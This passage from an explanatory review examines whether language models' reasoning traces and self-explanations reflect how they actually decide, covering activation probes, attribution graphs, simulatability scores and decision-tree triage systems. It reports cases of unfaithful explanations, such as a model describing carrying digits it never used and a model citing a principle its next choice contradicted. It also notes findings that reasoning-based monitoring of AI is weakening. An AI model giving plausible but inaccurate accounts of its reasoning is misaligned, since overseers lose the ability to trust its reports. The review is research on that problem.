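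Mendi and Bent trained probes to predict the model's decision from its activations at several points in the trace, and compared them with a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The classifier had an AUC of 0.63. A probe before the reasoning scored 0.66, and probes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through scored between 0.64 and 0.68. A probe at the end of the trace scored 0.98.

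The researchers also fine-tuned a version of the same model to answer directly. They could read its decision at the end of the prompt with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.62 from the words alone. This control shows that their method can detect an early decision when there is one, and that a model can decide early or late on the same task, depending on how it was trained and whether it reasons first.

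Before the reasoning began, a probe could already identify which of five kinds of gap the conversation contained, such as a factual error or an undefined term, with a balanced accuracy of 51% (chance is 20%). By the end of the trace, accuracy had dropped to 34%. The model seems to have encoded the kind of gap before working out how to respond to it.

The jump to 0.98 calls for the same caution as Han and colleagues' results. By the end of the trace, the model has usually written its conclusion and is about to give its decision, so the probe may be detecting the text already written or the next word. The score shows that the decision was present by then, but the model could have made it at any time in the last quarter of the trace. The analysis also used only 196 examples. When Mendi and Bent repeated it on complete conversations instead of short reconstructed ones, they found a modest early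 signal that the words alone did not explain.

Another experiment tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. Cutting the trace short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing text with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Disrupting the usual format therefore has an effect of its own, and a simple deletion test would have exaggerated the importance of the reasoning. The real first half of the trace still brought decisions closer to the original ones than filler did, by a modest but statistically reliable amount. This shows that the early part of the trace influenced the decision before a probe could read it.

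### Decisions made in a single pass

Lindsey and colleagues examined answers that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave before writing any explanation. They trained a more interpretable network with 30 million features to imitate parts of the model. They used this network to draw attribution graphs, which show how features activated by the prompt strengthen or weaken other features and finally the answer. The graphs describe the imitation, so the researchers checked them by suppressing the corresponding features in the real model.

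One prompt was the sum 36 + 59, which the model, when asked, explained by the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The graph instead showed two routes working in parallel:

- A rough route combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and produced "a sum near 92".
- A precise route used only the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5.

Together, the two results give 95. The model's explanation is correct that the last digits determined the 5, but the graph shows no carrying, and the tens digit came from the rough estimate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe the schoolbook method from explanations in its training text, but developed the two routes through training on predicting the right answers.

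A medical case gave a better match. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances". Its features for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure, were active although the word was not in the prompt. The pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by the blood pressure. Features for bile duct and gallbladder disorders, an alternative diagnosis, were also active.

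When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the alternative. The original answer therefore depended on preeclampsia. After answering, the model wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia and that visual disturbances were a warning sign. This explanation correctly named the diagnosis behind the answer but omitted that the pregnancy had more influence than the blood pressure.

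Another of its medical explanations is harder to assess. A man had become tired and short of breath over a month, and his ankles were swollen. The model recommended asking about chest pain and explained that chest pain could indicate a heart attack or a related condition. In the graph, the features for those conditions received only weak input from the man's symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared possible diagnoses or was responding to the fact that some heart conditions are immediately life-threatening. Readers can't see this difference from the text, because the explanation is as fluent as the one about preeclampsia.

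These cases show what can happen inside a model, but not how often it happens. The researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

### Which decisions need the written steps?

A model seems to decide early when it can do so in a single pass, as when it recognises an anachronism, adds two small numbers or, in many cases, matches a request to a tool. Written steps matter more when each conclusion depends on an earlier one, as in logical deduction and elimination puzzles. They also matter when a model behaves very differently without them, as Qwen3-8B did in group conversations. None of these studies tested choosing between four cereals in a table or planning a week's meals within a budget, but by this pattern a model probably decides early in the first task and not in the second.

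Comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning roughly indicates which kind of decision it is facing. If the answers are usually the same, the model didn't need the written steps to reach them, though the trace may still affect the outcome, as the misleading arguments about anachronisms did.

The boundary may also depend on the model's size. Most of the probe experiments used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading ones. A small model may need to write out its steps to solve a puzzle that a larger model solves before it starts writing. This matters for oversight because developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that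 several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

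## Do the explanations help anyone predict what the model will do?

A trace can leave out most of a model's computation and still help people predict its choices. Suppose a shopper asks a model to pick a cereal, and the trace reads, "I chose the oat flakes because they have the least sugar of the cereals under $5." If the model really applies this rule, the shopper can predict what it will choose after prices change. Someone who saw only the choice would have to guess whether sugar, price or fibre mattered.

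Researchers use the term simulatability for how well an observer can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the input, the output and the explanation, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes. Counterfactual simulation suits decision traces better because a trace often reveals the decision it explains.

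### Measuring the gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns counterfactual simulation into a score. A model classifies a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the case, the answer and a similar case, and predicts how the first model will classify the similar one. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

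NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%, so its NSG is 0.0955/0.2750, or about 35%. The same 9.55-point rise from 90% would have given an NSG of 95.5%, because it would have removed almost all the errors. The score is zero if explanations don't help and negative if they make predictions worse.

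The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five other models or family members as predictors. They used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets covering heart disease, diabetes, the recurrence of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Except in the dilemmas, both cases in a pair came from real records and differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids describing impossible patients. When the researchers applied the rewriting method of Matton and colleagues to the breast cancer data, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

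Averaged across subjects, explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. NSG also varied widely by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. For the dilemmas, every Gemma 3 model's explanations made predictions worse.

No explanation could have achieved a perfect score, because the models sometimes give different answers when asked the same question again. The researchers estimated this limit for two models by asking the questions repeatedly. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The two models' explanations reached about 35%, so random variation accounts for only part of the shortfall.

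### Would another model's explanation do as well?

An explanation might help a predictor just by supplying relevant medical knowledge. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for each kind of explanation, averaged over the three strongest models in each family.

| Family of the model being predicted | Its own explanation | Another model's explanation |
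|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were consistently better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. Some of the advantage could come from hidden reasoning that the model can reread, but the Gemma models, which produce no hidden reasoning, also had a small advantage.

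The table also shows that another model's explanation delivers about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the predictive value doesn't depend on the model having any insight into its own decision. The remaining tenth could also arise without such insight. Two models can agree about one patient but generally give age different weight when diagnosing heart disease. A model's explanation will tend to reflect its own general weighting, which also affects its answer about the next patient, even if the explanation doesn't describe how the model reached this particular diagnosis.

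In the Qwen 3 family, the short explanations in the models' replies helped predictors more than the reasoning the models had written beforehand, which was about five times as long. The researchers suggest that the useful information is harder to find in the reasoning, and that only the explanation prompt asks for the important features. An explanation can apparently be more useful for predicting a model's future answers even if it is not a more complete record of how the model made its choice.

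### Explanations that mislead

In one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, the principle still required the car to continue, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted the wrong choice.

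*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, and was between 5% and 9% for the leading models. These figures probably overstate the harm the explanations did. By the definition in the paper's appendix, they include cases in which the predictors would have been wrong even without the explanation, and some errors reflect random variation in the model's answers.

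The income predictions showed no sign that the models were hiding the influence of sensitive characteristics. Misleading explanations were no more common when a person's race, sex or age changed, but they were more common when education or occupation did. In the breast cancer cases, they were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. The researchers think the models mostly have trouble explaining how they use complicated, relevant facts.

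### Why mentioning everything shouldn't count

An older group of tests checks whether an explanation mentions the words that change a model's answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-72B read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and had to judge whether the text implied that the man was outdoors. At first, the model was almost certain that the text didn't settle the question. When "the building" was changed to "the greyish building", it gave a 93.8% probability that he was outdoors. Its explanation was that he was sweeping the ground, with no mention of the colour.

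The original version of this test, the Counterfactual Test, inserts many random words into the question and counts only those that change the answer. The score is the share of these words that the explanation mentions. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation, although this doesn't show the reader which words mattered.

The Correlational Counterfactual Test fixes this problem by also considering words that have little or no effect. It calculates the correlation between how far each word shifts the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it. A model that mentions everything gains nothing, because it mentions irrelevant words just as often as important ones. Siegel and colleagues also propose a simpler version that records only whether the answer changed:

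*φ* = (*T* − *F*) √(*p*(1 − *p*)) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

*p* is the share of inserted words that change the answer, and *q* is the share of inserted words that the explanations mention. *T* is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, and *F* is the share of the other inserted words that they mention.

However, the correlation depends on *p*, which has more to do with the researchers' choice of words than with the explanations. On one dataset, only 1.4% of the insertions changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B. Here are invented figures for a model that writes either brief or detailed explanations:

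| Explanations | *T* | *F* | Correlation if 1.4% of words change the answer | Correlation if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 50% | 5% | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Detailed | 95% | 50% | 0.11 | 0.50 |

When important words are rare, detailed explanations score lower on the correlation because they mention many irrelevant words. When half the words are important, detailed and concise explanations score the same. In the real experiment, asking Qwen2.5-72B for concise explanations also raised its scores, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement in faithfulness.

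Siegel and colleagues introduce F-AUROC, a measure that treats the explanation as a detector of important words. They ask the model for explanations at five levels of detail, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plot *T* against *F* for each. They then draw a line through the outermost points and the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), and measure the area under it. The two styles in the table would give an area of about 0.83. A model that always repeats the whole question is at (1, 1) and scores 0.5, the lowest possible score. A model scores 1 if it can mention every important word and no others. The score doesn't depend on how many of the inserted words are important or how wordy the model tends to be.

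### Do larger models explain themselves better?

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families on three sets of common-sense and language questions. Most were open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They calculated F-AUROC for the models trained to follow instructions, including proprietary models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Within each family, larger models scored higher. Models that answered the questions more accurately also tended to score higher on every measure, most consistently on F-AUROC.

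The relationship between NSG and model size is less clear. NSG rose steadily from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 35.6% for the largest, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%, below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 33.8%. Gemma 3 4B scored highest. Size may therefore help mainly until a model is moderately capable. More reasoning effort improved NSG slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and not at all for GPT-5.2.

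A better model could also score higher without having better access to its own reasoning. When the researchers inserted "exultantly" into a claim that a teacher wanted her class to enjoy a field trip, Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer and cited the word. A careful human reader probably would too. Siegel and colleagues point out that an accurate model's real reasons on such tasks are also likely to be the plausible ones. Their results don't show what happens when a model decides for a reason that its users would reject. The measure also checks only whether the word appears, so an explanation that dismissed "greyish" as irrelevant would count as mentioning it.

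### People gain more confidence than accuracy

The NSG results come from AI predictors, and people may benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, given its answer to a related question. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With 700 predictions in each condition, the two-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, and it doesn't justify such a large increase in confidence.

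The volunteers' notes suggest when explanations help. Some successfully applied a criterion from the explanation to the new question. Others guessed correctly without the explanation, then changed their minds because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail in it. One reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

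AI judges appeared to benefit far more. Accuracy rose by about 31 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. But the judges could decline to predict, and the weaker one scored only 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions before seeing any explanations, which is worse than guessing. Part of its gain may therefore come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge agreed with their predictions only about 60% of the time.

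AI predictors can also ignore the explanation and solve the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that identifies a person's occupation from a biography. The classifiers were wrong in half the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. With only a task description and the category names, predictors scored above 70% on several datasets, which means they often shared the classifiers' mistakes. Adding explanations usually changed their scores little.

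Hiding the category names created a different problem, because the most successful "explanation" only revealed which name belonged to which label, for instance that "Class 0" meant surgeon. It contained no information about how the classifier worked. NSG avoids the first problem by subtracting the accuracy that predictors achieve without an explanation. But an explanation can still score well by making the task easier to solve, which may be why other models' explanations worked almost as well.

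### Ordinary criteria and unusual influences

Explanations seem to help least when a model does something unexpected. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched replies to real users' prompts for such behaviour, then had an AI agent edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently suggested the wrong range.

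The researchers asked two Qwen models to explain their unexpected behaviour, and gave the explanations to five predictors of varying ability. The predictors judged whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. They did no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone. Training the Qwen models on the agent's findings made their explanations more specific. This helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the details were often wrong.

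Karvonen and colleagues suggest that different tasks may explain the contrast with the positive NSG results. A model that classifies patients by age and blood pressure probably applies criteria that also sound sensible in an explanation. The study included the Gemma error because sensible criteria didn't predict it. The null result has limits, though, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, and three tools that read the model's activations didn't help the predictors either.

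The researchers also didn't find any sign that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Given the same training data, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This tests a trained ability to predict rather than spontaneous explanations, so it doesn't directly contradict the small advantage in the NSG study.

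An explanation that improves predictions, whatever its source, contains information about how the model tends to decide, but it does not necessarily show what caused a particular decision. Suppose a model chooses the lowest-sugar cereal under $5 in 95 of 100 related cases, and in the other five takes whichever box has a best-seller tag. Its explanation always cites sugar and price. If a reader could predict 70 of the choices without the explanation and 95 with it, the NSG would be 25/30, or 83%, far above any model's average in the study. The explanation would still be wrong about the five choices based on the tag.

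## Does following a decision tree make the stated path the real one?

When a model chooses freely, it can cite almost any reason for its choice, which makes the explanation hard to check. A decision tree, such as those emergency departments use for triage, fixes the possible reasons in advance. A model that follows one can report its path as a few short answers to the tree's questions. Anyone can compare those answers with the tree, but a match doesn't show that the model reached its decision by answering the questions.

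### One patient, three questions

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) sorts emergency patients into five levels. As *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* describes it, level 1 is for patients who need an immediate life-saving intervention and level 5 is for those whose treatment can safely wait. A file of triage prompts for language models, *Prompt for a) individual models and b) ensemble setting*, gives the rules in order:

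1. If the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention, such as help with breathing, assign level 1.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is at high risk, confused or lethargic, or in severe pain or distress, assign level 2.
3. Otherwise, count the kinds of resources the patient will need. None gives level 5, one gives level 4, and two or more give level 3.
4. If a level 3 patient has dangerous vital signs, consider level 2.

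Laboratory tests, imaging and intravenous fluids each count as a resource, but a physical examination or a tablet does not.

Suppose a 30-year-old woman has twisted her ankle on the stairs. The ankle is swollen and she can't put weight on it. She is alert, rates her pain at 5 out of 10, and has a normal pulse, breathing rate and oxygen level. She doesn't need a life-saving intervention, and she isn't at high risk or in severe pain. She will need an X-ray and a painkiller tablet, which together count as one resource, so she belongs in level 4.

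Suppose a model writes out exactly this path and assigns level 4. Three separate questions arise:

- **Does the path obey the tree?** It would not if the model had skipped the question about high risk or counted the tablet as a resource.
- **Does the answer follow from the path?** It would not if the model had counted one resource and then assigned level 3.
- **Did the path produce the answer?** The model may have recognised a twisted ankle as a typical level 4 case and then filled in the answers that lead there.

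A reader who has the decision tree can check from the text whether the stated path follows the tree and leads to the answer given. Testing whether the path produced the answer requires an experiment, such as changing "one resource" to "two" in the trace and checking whether the model changes its answer to level 3.

A model can cite the right reasons and still assign the wrong triage level. An article from INFORMS (2026), a professional association for operations research, reports that a model assigned the correct ESI level in 56% of cases but cited the same risk factors as the ESI handbook in 90%. If both figures cover the same cases, the model cited the handbook's factors but chose the wrong level in at least 34% of them.

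A stated path can follow the decision tree and still reach the right answer through the wrong branch. One worked example in the prompt file describes a patient with chest pressure and a numb left arm. The example's answer correctly gives level 2, but it records "high-risk situation" as 0 and "severe pain or distress" as 1, although the patient's record contains no pain score. These symptoms can signal a heart attack, so the patient belongs in level 2 because of the risk. A model that learns from the example may copy the mistake.

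### The whole tree at once, or one question at a time

The file uses the tree in two ways. One prompt gives the model all the rules and asks for a single structured record, which lists the ESI level first, then where to send the patient, how confident the model is, and finally the answer for each branch. The path is therefore an answer-first trace, and the listed answers can't have produced the level unless the model had already worked through the tree in hidden reasoning.

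The other way is to have a program send the model one question at a time. Each prompt contains the patient's full data and the guidelines for that question, and the model returns an answer with its reasoning. The program then either assigns a level or sends the next question.

Asking a model to work step by step may bring its triage levels closer to those that nurses assign. In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) compared the models' levels with the nurses' for 16,107 adult walk-in patients at a German emergency department. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, and only a stepwise strategy reached the top score. When the researchers tested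 reproducibility, the outputs varied substantially in 23% of cases.

Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of the two designs in *Arbor*. They work for Sword Health, a digital physical therapy company that built the system they describe and has a stake in the result. The company took the test conversations from its own triage service. Its decision tree has 449 nodes and 980 links, and takes up about 120,000 tokens when written out in full.

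Arbor shows the model only part of the decision tree at a time. Software looks up the current node and gives the model that node's question, the possible next nodes, the conversation so far and some facts about the patient. The model writes its reasoning, then either picks a next node or stays at the current one because it needs more information. If it moves, the software repeats the process from the new node, so one informative message from the patient can move the conversation past several questions. A model then writes the reply in a separate call.

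The researchers marked by hand the correct next node for each of the 174 turns in 20 conversations between patients and clinicians. They ran ten models or model settings five times on every turn, both with Arbor and with the whole tree in the prompt. The table shows how often the models reached the correct node.

| Model | Whole tree in one prompt | Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 82.8% | 90.8% |
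| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.3% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38.3% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| Average of all ten | 58.8% | 88.2% |

Arbor was also about 14 times cheaper per turn, because the model didn't have to reread the whole tree each time. Silva and colleagues conclude that with Arbor, accuracy depends mainly on the system's design, not the model's strength, though Qwen3 30B is a clear exception. The gain may be much smaller for a tree like the ESI, which fits in a few lines. The comparison also changes several things at once, including prompt length, the number of calls and whether choosing is separate from writing, so it can't show which of them helped.

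With 88% accuracy per turn and an average of 8.7 turns per conversation, only about a third of conversations would be free of errors if errors occurred independently. Some of the errors may have been harmless, though, because the scoring also counted a model's request for clarification as an error when the clinician had moved on.

In Arbor, one model call chooses the node and passes its reasoning to a second call, which writes the reply. The patient reads only the reply. Three physical therapists judged 97.3% of Arbor's messages acceptable, compared with 100% for the single prompt, but they rated clinical quality and tone, not whether the reasoning behind a message describes how the model chose the node.

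### What the program guarantees

The stepwise ESI program calculates the level from the model's answers:

level = *T*(life-saving need, high risk, resources, vital signs)

*T* is ordinary code, and the model has no influence on the level after it gives its answers. The recorded path therefore follows the tree in the code, and that path determined the level. A reader can check this by changing a recorded answer and running the code again.

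But the code may implement the wrong decision tree. In the prompt file, the stepwise program handles resources and vital signs differently from the rules in the single prompt.

| Resources needed | Vital signs | Level by the single prompt's rules | Level by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal or abnormal | 5 | 5 |
| One | Normal | 4 | 5 |
| One | Abnormal | 4 | 4 |
| Two or more | Normal | 3 | 3 |
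| Two or more | Abnormal | 3, or 2 on review | 3 |

The program would therefore assign level 5 to the woman with the twisted ankle. It would also assign level 5 to a patient with shoulder pain in one of the file's own worked examples, which lists the correct level as 4. The log would accurately record how the program reached the wrong level, which at least makes the mistake easy to find. The program also includes a question about the vital signs of patients who need two or more resources, but doesn't use the answer. A step can therefore appear in the log without affecting the outcome, although here a reader can see this from the code.

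The log also doesn't show how the model arrived at each answer. Every prompt includes the whole patient record and identifies the task as ESI classification. A model could therefore recognise the ankle as a level 4 case and answer "one resource" because that answer leads to level 4, and the log would look the same. The reasoning given with each answer is a small decision trace and raises the same doubts as a longer one. A tree would not by itself have corrected ChatGPT Health's advice on the asthma attack, because the disputed judgment, whether the man was in danger, falls within a single node. A stricter program could make it harder for the model to work backwards from a level by giving it only the facts each question requires and leaving out the name of the index.

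*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) shows how well a system can perform when its code is correct but its individual answers are unreliable. A language model turned a medical guideline into a decision tree, which the researchers then checked. The model had sometimes miscounted how many criteria a rule required. Code then took GPT-4o through the tree with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has a thunderclap headache (a sudden, extremely severe one), and recorded every answer. For rules like "at least two of these three features", the code asked about each feature separately and counted the yes answers.

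The test used 323 invented patients with headaches, lower back pain or possible prostate cancer. Most of them needed a referral (98 of the 128 headache patients, all 99 back pain patients and 91 of the 96 prostate patients). The system referred every patient who needed it, but a system that referred everybody would have done the same. Judging by its precision of 0.82 for headaches, it also referred about 21 or 22 of the 30 headache patients who didn't need a referral.

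The system did worse at choosing the specific action that the guideline called for. The researchers scored this by F1, which combines the share of the system's choices that are correct with the share of correct choices that it finds. A perfect system scores 1. The system scored 0.77 for prostate cancer, where most questions depend on laboratory values, 0.72 for back pain and 0.44 for headaches. These scores may be optimistic because a language model wrote the patients' notes from the same trees, so the test couldn't reveal a tree that misrepresented its guideline.

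Deng and colleagues attribute many of the headache errors to negation. The notes contained phrases such as "denies neurological deficits", and the system tended to refer such patients anyway. It also usually stopped earlier in the tree than the guideline required. If GPT-4o answers "yes" to a question about neurological deficits that the note rules out, and the code sends the patient to a specialist, the log correctly shows that this "yes" caused the referral. But it can't show why GPT-4o misread the note.

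### Explanations that draw on the same steps as the answer

If a model works through a decision tree without code to enforce the path, its explanation may not match its answer at all. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, fine-tuned five models to imitate decision trees. One tree assigned a pair of numbers to class 0 or 1 using seven comparisons, such as whether 0.923 is less than 0.3562. Another decided whether to issue a mortgage, based on facts such as the applicant's income and debts.

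The models learned two commands: "ANSWER", to give only the result, and "EXPLAIN", to give every comparison and then the result. They carried out each command without access to their response to the other. In one version, they responded directly. In another, they first wrote a short string of digits recording the outcome of each comparison and the final class, and they could use this string for both responses. The table gives the range across the five models.

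| Tree | Shared string | Correct answers | Explanations with the correct result | Answer and explanation agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | No | 45.0–52.0% | 97.5–99.5% | 43.5–50.5% |
| Numbers | Yes | 71.5–87.5% | 71.5–87.5% | 99.5–100% |
| Mortgage | No | 81.0–86.5% | 93.5–99.0% | 82.0–87.5% |
| Mortgage | Yes | 97.0–100% | 97.0–100% | 100% |

Without the string, the models' explanations of the number tree were almost always right, but their answers were no better than guesses. A model could write out the comparisons one by one in its explanation, but it had to produce the answer immediately. A reader who saw a correct path next to a correct answer would have had no reason to suspect that the answer was luck.

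With the string, the answers and explanations agreed almost perfectly, even when both were wrong. On the number tree, the average accuracy of the explanations also fell from 98.5% to 80.2%. The earlier explanations described the correct path through the tree, while the later ones described the path the model had recorded, including its mistakes. This makes the later explanations more useful for finding out why the model gave a wrong answer.

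Cahlik and colleagues also flipped digits in the string at random for one model, Llama 3 8B. Almost all the changes carried over into the answers and explanations, so both depended on the string. But the last digit of the string is the final class, and they flipped that too, so the answer may have just copied it. The experiment doesn't show that the model worked out this digit from the comparisons before it.

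### The order on the page and the order in the model

A model that writes a path through a tree may represent the tree internally, and this representation can be tested. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, gave open-weight models small trees of three or seven numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path between nodes. They recorded the activations at each node in the model's final answer and trained two kinds of probe. One predicted a node's depth, meaning how many steps it is from the root, the node at the top. The other looked for a projection *B* that turns distances between activations into distances in the tree:

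‖*B***x**ᵢ − *B***x**ⱼ‖ ≈ number of steps between nodes *i* and *j*

Both probes worked well in the middle and later layers of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and they worked better when the model had solved the problem. The distance probe also worked on trees deeper than those it was trained on, but the depth probe did much worse on them.

To find out whether the model used this information, the researchers removed it. They took the directions that the probes had found and deleted that part of the activations while the model solved the problem again:

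**x**′ = **x** − *P***x**

*P***x** is the part of **x** that lies along those directions. Deleting it lowered the model's accuracy about as much as deleting the six directions in which its activations varied most during reasoning. This is good evidence that the probe's directions matter, though, as Dawes and colleagues acknowledge, they may also carry other information. The effect was weaker on a set of math word problems, where deleting the probe's directions lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.75 points for random directions.

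These results suggest that the model has something like a map of the tree. They don't show the order in which it found the path, particularly since the researchers measured the model while it was writing its final answer.

A much smaller model works out a path in the opposite order from the one in which it writes it. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. They repeated a 2024 experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues after fixing flaws in the data and the scoring. The prompt lists the parent-child links in random order, then names the root and one leaf, a node at the bottom of the tree. The model must write the path from the root to the leaf, and it gets the entire path right 99.9% of the time.

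In one example, the path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9. The model can't find it by starting at node 4, because node 4 has two children and nothing yet shows which one leads to 9. Working up from 9 is easier because every node has only one parent. At the end of the prompt, before writing anything, the model looks up the parent of 9 and finds 5. The next layer finds 2, the parent of 5, and later layers find 8 and then 4. The model then writes the path in reverse. If a path has more steps than the model has layers, the model appears to work out several sections in parallel and join them.

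Reading "4, 8, 2, 5, 9" as a record of the search would therefore be wrong, although every step is correct and the path obeys the tree. Training a two-layer model confirmed that the order matters. The model reached 99.7% accuracy after two rounds when it could write the path from leaf to root, because each node gave it what it needed to look up the next one, but only 54% after 50 rounds when it had to write from root to leaf.

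A model can also work through a problem in the order it writes. In another task, a two-layer model received rules such as "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" and had to decide whether one letter leads to another. It wrote out the chain link by link, using each link to find the next, then checked whether the target letter appeared in that chain. The model's attention patterns suggest that the written path produced the answer, but Maltoni and Ferrara did not test this by changing the activations.

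In an earlier version of this task, the prompts whose answer was "no" always contained one extra letter. A model trained to give only a yes or a no learned to count the different letters instead of learning to follow the rules. If such a model had also learned to write out a chain on request, its explanations could have been correct every time and still have had nothing to do with how it chose its answers.

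All these models are tiny and learned a single task, so large language models may work differently. But the ESI requires only a few judgments about one patient, and a large model can plausibly make them all before it writes the first "no".

### When a formal rule gives the verdict

Some decisions depend on written conditions, such as the entry requirements of a clinical trial. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) introduces VERDICT, a system in which a language model translates these requirements and a patient's record into logical formulas. A solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then makes the decision.

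Suppose a trial accepts only patients with stage IV cancer and a kidney function score of at least 60. A patient has stage III cancer, and the record doesn't mention kidney function. The solver rejects the patient because stage III contradicts the requirements. A second calculation finds the smallest set of changes to the patient's known values that would reverse the verdict, in this case changing stage III to stage IV. It also lists the condition that eligibility would still depend on, a kidney score of at least 60. The reasons and the verdict come from the same formula, so changing the stated conditions must change the verdict.

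The researchers tested whether this also holds for systems that decide in ordinary language. They collected cases in which such a system had rejected a patient, edited the record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and ran the system again. Unlike single deletions, this test resolves all the stated reasons together. The best system, which used chain of thought with GPT-4.1, reversed its verdict in 65.0% of cases. A system that judged eligibility directly did so in 48.9%, or 57.7% when the prompt asked which changes would make the patient eligible. Another system reversed its verdict in only 26.6%, though the researchers had to give it a different prompt for this test.

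A language model made the edits, and a clinician who checked a sample considered about 80% of them valid. If none of the faulty edits reversed a verdict, the reversal rates of 48.9% to 65.0% would rise to between 61% and 81% among valid edits. A system may also have given a true reason but left out another. If it rejected a patient because of both cancer stage and age but mentioned only the stage, correcting the stage would not reverse the verdict. The explanation would be incomplete rather than invented, but it could still mislead a patient into expecting to qualify once the stage changed.

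Another experiment tested whether a model's verdict follows from steps that are already complete. The researchers gave GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini a checked list of conditions, the patient's value for each one, and a value chosen by an explicit policy wherever the record had a gap. The models only had to combine these into a verdict, which code can do without error. They reached the verdict that the policy required in 71% to 81% of cases, depending on the model and prompt.

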